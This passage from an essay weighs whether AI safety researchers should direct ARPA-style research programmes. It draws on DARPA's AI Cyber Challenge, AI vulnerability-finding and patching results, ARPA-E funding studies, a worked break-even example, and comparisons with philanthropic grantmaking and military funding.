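Repairs were less dependable. As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues checked the work of two simpler AI repair agents by hand. Of the repairs that had passed every automatic test, 38 percent from one agent and 46 percent from the other were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and one made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Most of the finalists' systems had lower error rates but made the same kinds of mistake.

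### The programme or the models?

DARPA probably doesn't deserve credit for the whole rise from 37 to 86 percent. Commercial language models improved a great deal between the two rounds, and the organisers themselves took the jump as a sign of how fast AI was advancing. The final also used different projects and rules, gave teams larger budgets, and included only the best seven teams. To separate these causes, DARPA would have needed to enter a simple system of its own in both rounds and upgrade only its language model. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future organisers enter a baseline system.

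Their two repair agents offer a partial substitute. Under laboratory conditions, the agents together repaired 36 of the 63 planted flaws. The seven finalists together repaired 43, including 16 that neither agent could repair. The specialised systems therefore added something, but fairly simple agents built on good models could already repair more than half of the flaws. The agents also had an easier job, since they did not have to run unattended for six days or share their time among dozens of challenges.

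General models soon did well without a competition. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. AI would probably have become good at finding flaws by about then even without DARPA's contest. The challenge may have drawn the AI companies' attention to the problem sooner, but nobody has shown that it did.

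DARPA's more distinctive contribution was to have dozens of expert teams work on repairing flaws as well as finding them, and to test the teams publicly on flaws whose locations the organisers knew. The competition also changed some experts' minds. Taesoo Kim led Team Atlanta, whose system combined AI with traditional tools. He told The Record (*DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition*, 2025) that AI raised the bar significantly but that "giving up on traditional tools is not the way to go".

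### What happened to the tools

All seven finalists published their systems, as the rules required. Seven months after the final, *OSS-CRS*, a paper by Chin, Kim and colleagues, found these systems "largely unusable" by anyone except the teams that had built them. Each depended on the competition's cloud set-up, which the organisers had since shut down, and Team Atlanta's needed more than 20 virtual machines. The scoring gave teams no reason to make their code easy for a volunteer programmer to run, though Trail of Bits did produce a version for laptops.

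Chin and colleagues, from the laboratory behind the winning system, built a framework that lets such systems run on ordinary machines. Team Atlanta has used it to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, according to Woeste. Another finalist, the Fuzzing Brain team, found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers have fixed 36 of them. The Open Source Security Foundation now hosts both tools.

DARPA and ARPA-H also tried to encourage adoption by offering $1.4 million for work on important real-world software, with limits of $10,000 per project and $200,000 per team. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000 of the money. Companies that run critical infrastructure were harder to persuade. Some did not see how the systems would work on their equipment, and others could not get permission to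 try them. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five such companies. Trail of Bits had more success with the US health department, in a project that has fixed many flaws in medical devices.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By late 2026, checking and repairing possible software flaws had become harder than finding them. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos model for finding and fixing flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself, and its public dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws as of 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94 percent to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, who to its knowledge had repaired 629, or about one in eight.

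Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives a lower number, 217 repaired and 4,866 more reported. His figures come from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on security flaws. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck counted only the entries Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair. The higher number is the better measure of repairs, though it still leaves more than 4,000 reported flaws open. Many of the reports are recent, and neither count includes repairs Glasswing's partners make to their own products.

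The queue is long partly because people have to check what the AI finds. Anthropic calls human review the limiting step, and it sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no security flaw. By contrast, security engineers reproduced each of the 27 real flaws from DARPA's final before anybody contacted the maintainers, which would be much harder with 38,000 findings.

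Carney's emphasis on repair looks well judged in this light, but automatic repair is still unreliable. In 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six serious and unusually complex flaws to repair (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). The models seldom blocked every route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. Heldt, Turk and colleagues tested models on undisclosed flaws (*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, 2026). The models scored higher at repair than at attack in two software environments and lower in three. After a repair had stopped the first attack, a different attack still succeeded in 92 of 524 further tests.

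## Leverage against lost research time

Dalrymple and Adams each set the direction for dozens of teams, which neither could have done from a laboratory. But both could have spent those years on their own technical work, and someone else would have had the chance to direct a programme instead.

Fisher's comparison of a DARPA manager with a professor begins one step lower, with the graduate student, who knows every detail of one project. At each step up, a researcher gives up detail in exchange for scope. Her advice was for academics who might go to DARPA, and she did not mention AI safety. To carry it over to safety, one needs three premises:

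1. A director steers far more research than one person can do.
2. The director steers it better than the next-best candidate would.
3. The improvement is worth more than the research the director gives up.

The first is clearly true of a programme as large as Safeguarded AI. The second is much harder to establish, and the third depends on the second.

### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose a researcher costs £200,000 a year, including overheads and computing. Safeguarded AI's £59 million would then buy 295 researcher-years. A director who serves for three years breaks even by making that work more valuable than a replacement would, by a fraction

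*g* = 3*k* / 295

where *k* is the director's own productivity as a researcher, relative to the average researcher in the programme. An average researcher (*k* = 1) needs an improvement of about 1 percent. Somebody ten times as productive (*k* = 10) needs about 10 percent.

A director could achieve a 1 percent improvement just by moving £600,000 from a worthless project to an average one. But a director whose choices are 5 percent worse than the replacement's loses the equivalent of 15 researcher-years, on top of the three given up.

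The example also assumes that all 295 researcher-years depend on the director. Some teams might have done the same work with other funding. A young field may also have too few good teams to absorb £59 million, in which case part of the budget buys research of little value. The table shows how the break-even point changes if half of the work would have happened anyway, and if only a quarter of the budget goes to good teams while the rest achieves nothing.

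| Assumption | Researcher-years at stake | Break-even, average researcher | Break-even, ten times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole budget counts | 295 | 1% | 10% |
| Half the work would have happened anyway | 148 | 2% | 20% |
| Only a quarter of the budget finds good teams | 74 | 4% | 41% |
| Both | 37 | 8% | 81% |

In the last case, an average researcher could still reasonably take the job, but an exceptional one should probably keep doing research. The argument is therefore strongest for people who judge research very well and whose own research is good but not exceptional.

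These estimates assume that the replacement would have run a similar programme. At ARIA that is unlikely, because candidates from every field compete for the same places. If the next candidate would have worked on crops or batteries, AI safety gains the whole programme rather than a few percent of it. Even after both discounts, the gain is 37 researcher-years, compared with the 3 or 30 that the director gives up. Anyone who also cares about crops and batteries has to subtract what the other programme would have achieved.

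Applicants lose research time too. Jackel (2019), in *Program Management at DARPA*, recalls receiving five to ten times as many proposals as he could fund and having perhaps a hundred to read. A good proposal takes several people about a month, according to Ranka (2019), in *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation*. If "several" means three, a hundred proposals take 25 researcher-years, far more than the three years of research the director gives up. A replacement director would probably have used as much of applicants' time, so this loss is more a reason against running the programme than against taking the job. Directors can reduce it by asking for short outlines first, as DARPA managers later did.

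The break-even point is an average, and programmes vary widely in how much they achieve. Ranka says that typically five or ten DARPA programmes in a hundred meet their goals and pass into use, so a new director should expect to run one that doesn't. Matheny gives a much higher success rate for IARPA, but his measure doesn't require anyone to adopt the result.

### Do directors choose better?

The most detailed statistics come from ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA. Its directors recommend which projects to fund, and the agency's head nearly always agrees. Outside experts also score every full proposal from 1 to 5, so the directors' choices can be compared with an ordinary review panel's.

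*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) makes this comparison for 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. For a programme that funded nine projects, the cutoff falls just below the nine proposals with the highest average scores. Of 165 completed projects, costing $393 million, 55 percent came from below the cutoff. Directors did pay some attention to the scores, since each additional point raised a proposal's chance of funding by 19 percentage points. Between proposals with the same average, they tended to prefer the one that divided the reviewers, particularly if at least one reviewer loved it. They also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative".

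The projects that reviewers had ranked below the line did about as well as the others at producing papers, patent applications and commercial activity. So directors overruled the reviewers about half the time with no obvious gain or loss. Goldstein and Kearney could not observe what the rejected proposals would have achieved, and they stopped counting results after about six years, too soon for a breakthrough in energy to show. They also had too few decisions by each director to measure how directors differ, which is the subject of the second premise.

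Evidence from the same agency gives some support to active management. In *Know when to fold ‘em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found that ARPA-E staff often changed project budgets and timelines, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to good. The projects they cut back went on to produce less than others of similar final size. This may be because staff were good at spotting weak projects, but the cuts may also have damaged projects that would have recovered.

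There is better evidence that this kind of funding changes what scientists work on. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared the publications of scientists who received energy grants with those of a matched group. The funded scientists' research moved closer to the topic of the grant, and the shift was largest for grants from ARPA-E, which tries to attract newcomers. General calls from the NSF had less effect. This matters for the third row of the table because a director who can attract good people from other fields is less constrained by a shortage of safety teams.

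Two studies come closer to measuring the effect of individual managers. One, *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation*, a preliminary draft by Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy (2025), examines DARPA's spending from 2012 to 2019. Organisations where a programme's manager had once worked or studied later produced more patents, and more heavily cited ones, than other funded organisations. They had no such advantage when the manager had no tie to them. Managers may therefore know things about their former colleagues that a rival candidate would not, just as a safety researcher would know which safety groups do careful work. However, the connected organisations also received about $16 million to $20 million each on average, compared with $3 million to $5 million for the rest, and the extra money could explain part of their success.

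In *Buyers' role in innovation procurement*, Decarolis, de Rassenfosse and colleagues (2021) studied how the unexpected deaths of officials affected 1,750 US research contracts, most of them military. A 1 percent increase in the share of managers who died cut the number of patents per contract by 32 percent. Deaths in the six months before the award had most of the effect, which suggests that designing a call and choosing a team matter more than supervising the work afterwards. The size of the estimate calls for caution, since the average contract led to only 0.13 patents. More importantly, a sudden death leaves a gap and a grieving office, whereas an agency that loses a candidate can appoint another.

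None of these studies measures how much better one ARPA director is than the next candidate. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and two colleagues, 2018) explains that this would be hard to measure because one great success can justify many failures and may take decades to appear. All four had taken part in an official assessment of ARPA-E and are broadly sympathetic to the model, but they also describe a "dark side of discretion". The more freedom an agency gives its staff, the more its results depend on how good they are, and a director who leaves after three years may never answer for a bad programme.

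Azoulay and colleagues also cite evidence for letting scientists direct their own work. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, lets the scientists it supports choose and change their research, and they publish more high-impact papers than similar scientists whose government grants tie them to fixed aims. Azoulay and colleagues think the ARPA model suits young technologies with a clear mission and measurable goals, and they give "revolutionizing our understanding of the human brain" as an example of a goal that is too vague. Secure software easily meets these conditions, but research on whether an AI system has the values its developers intended may not, because there is no agreed way to measure success.

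### What former directors gained and gave up

A programme director can still do hands-on science. Jackel, a physicist who brought machine learning to DARPA's robotics programmes, spent much of his time testing robots in the mountains or the desert. He planned the trials using methods from experimental physics. He also suggested ways for the teams to use machine learning, which he knew better than most of them did. A safety researcher could do something similar by designing a programme's evaluations.

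An academic can keep a post to return to. Tufts University lent Fisher to DARPA under a scheme for non-profit employers, paid her salary and claimed it back, and she kept her tenure. Managers on this scheme can work for DARPA four days a week and spend the fifth on university work such as supervising doctoral students. In the worked example, this reduces the loss from 3 researcher-years to 2.4, and an average researcher's break-even point from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. ARIA's rule on days in London would make a similar arrangement easier for someone at a nearby university.

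Thomas Kenny, a mechanical engineer, had an equally smooth return. He left Stanford on a Friday, started at DARPA on the Monday, and four years later "just checked back in". He was one of six former managers on a DARPA podcast (2026). Of the other five, one is now the US Space Force's chief science officer and four have senior jobs at companies. Several credit DARPA with giving them the confidence and contacts for these jobs. Amber Walker, for example, was making multi-million-dollar decisions at 35. Such opportunities may benefit a safety researcher, but if a term leads to a career in industry, the field loses more than three years of research. Even a director who goes back may need time to catch up, and one more lost year would raise the break-even point by a third.

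Controlling funding also makes it harder to get honest opinions. Jackel's predecessor warned him that people who depended on him for funding would treat him like a king. Jackel found that he suddenly had many new friends and that nobody contradicted him. He concluded that a manager must remember "you are not as smart as the people surrounding you pretend that you are".

Leverage can go wrong when a director takes on too many programmes, because they nominally control more research but have less attention for improving any of it. Elliott told Statecraft that managers always want to sell the next big idea because they have so little time, and he described trying to run eight programmes while handing over fourteen technologies to users. Giuffrida and Raiteri (2022), in *Buyers’ Workload and R&D Procurement Outcomes*, found evidence that such overload matters, using unexpected retirements to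 isolate the effect of workload on research contracts at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. With the same budget and number of purchases, one additional officer raised the chance that a contract led to a patent by 2.5 percentage points.

The language tools that Elliott replaced with a large language model had cost $10 million to $12 million. At $250,000 per researcher-year, that would pay for 40 to 48 years of work, more than most people do in a career, whereas a researcher who backs the wrong method loses only a few years.

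These accounts come from people who chose the job, and most of them enjoyed it enough to recommend it. DARPA's podcast ends by inviting listeners to apply. Such accounts are good evidence that a researcher can do the job happily and return to a university, but not of how often that happens. People who turned the job down, or who left early and disappointed, might describe it less favourably.

### Giving away philanthropic money instead

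In 2025 and 2026, people in AI safety have argued about a closely related job, grantmaking. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, gave more than $400 million in 2025 and plans to give more than $1 billion in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide published in August 2026, argues that the field now has more money than its few grantmakers can spend well. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, estimates in the guide that a new grantmaker there would direct more than $30 million in the first year. He says that when Coefficient hires one fewer person, the money usually sits in an account for another year.

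If Muehlhauser is right, AI safety is shorter of grantmakers than of researchers, relative to the money available. That would strengthen the second premise considerably, because there would often be no one else to fill the post. However, the grants would otherwise be delayed rather than lost, so the gain is the value of having the work a year earlier. That could be large if very powerful AI is close and modest if it isn't. Coefficient is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours and a former employer of the guide's author, and Muehlhauser has posts to fill.

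Grantmakers help to create projects as well as fund them, which is part of the reason Coefficient doesn't simply give larger grants to organisations it already trusts. Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient, suggested that a policy institute start a fellowship it had already considered, and his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead. His colleague Catherine Brewer describes a quick grant to two researchers who were leaving a major AI laboratory to start an organisation. Both had other job offers, and she thinks a slower funder would probably have lost them. These examples are persuasive about individual grants, but they come from the funder's side and leave out the grants that failed.

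The guide describes several drawbacks of grantmaking. Grantmakers move quickly between subjects, so the job is a poor fit for people who like to stay with a problem until they solve it. Much of the work is confidential, which makes it hard to build a public record or earn credit for a good decision. Some grantmakers find it stressful to keep noticing gaps that they could fill themselves if they changed jobs.

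A programme director faces these costs in a milder form, because the job covers one technical subject for several years and the programme and its results are usually public. A director also has more control over the research than a safety grantmaker, who may attach conditions to a grant but often does little more afterwards than check in and give advice. Azoulay and colleagues classify funders by who comes up with the ideas and who controls the work. In an ARPA programme the funder does both, whereas the Gates Foundation chooses a problem and then lets researchers explore it freely.

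In return, a grantmaker can support things outside a research programme, such as policy campaigns, training schemes and new organisations, and has no fixed term. Donors can still overrule a grantmaker, much as ministers or agency heads can redirect a programme.

The two jobs also differ in what happens if a good candidate says no. ARIA has many applicants for each place, so it would fill the post, though probably with somebody from another field. Coefficient might leave its post empty. A safety researcher with offers from both therefore has a reason to prefer Coefficient, unless their idea needs one large, coordinated technical effort of the kind ARIA funds. 80,000 Hours recommends philanthropic grantmaking and mentions DARPA only as useful experience for it. Neither 80,000 Hours nor Fisher advises safety researchers to direct a state programme, so that advice rests on the combined argument.

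### Working for a defence or intelligence agency

DARPA's purpose is military. According to Ranka, "all our work is anchored to our defense mission", and a manager who forgets this will struggle to get a programme approved. In his best-known success, Kenny brought together specialists in microscopic machines and in packaging to make more stable timekeeping devices, which are now used in missiles as well as in telecommunications networks and aircraft.

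Those who oversee the agency can also narrow its purpose while programmes are running. Azoulay and colleagues describe how ARPA (now DARPA) moved away from long-term research during the Vietnam War. Under President Nixon, Congress required military funding to have a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". After a new director took over in 2001, the share of DARPA's funding going to academic researchers fell by half. A similar change could affect a safety programme, and if only a quarter of its work still served safety afterwards, the break-even points would be those in the third row of the table.

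Some people in AI safety object to military funding on principle. They regard armed forces as among the most dangerous users of AI and don't want to help them build reliable systems, because reliability makes a weapon more useful. The usual reply is that armed forces will develop AI whether or not safety researchers take part, and that an unpredictable weapon is worse for everybody than a predictable one. Research funded by defence or intelligence agencies can also help civilians. Examples include the open-source tools from the AI Cyber Challenge and IARPA's published work on backdoors.

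The reply is convincing for defensive work of this kind, which protects hospitals as well as armies. It is less convincing for research that would make autonomous weapons reliable. If a military isn't using such a weapon because it is unreliable, making it reliable puts it into service. A researcher should judge each programme separately before applying, since a manager who leaves in protest halfway through leaves the budget to someone with fewer doubts. The objection is much weaker for ARIA and ARPA-H, which are not military agencies.
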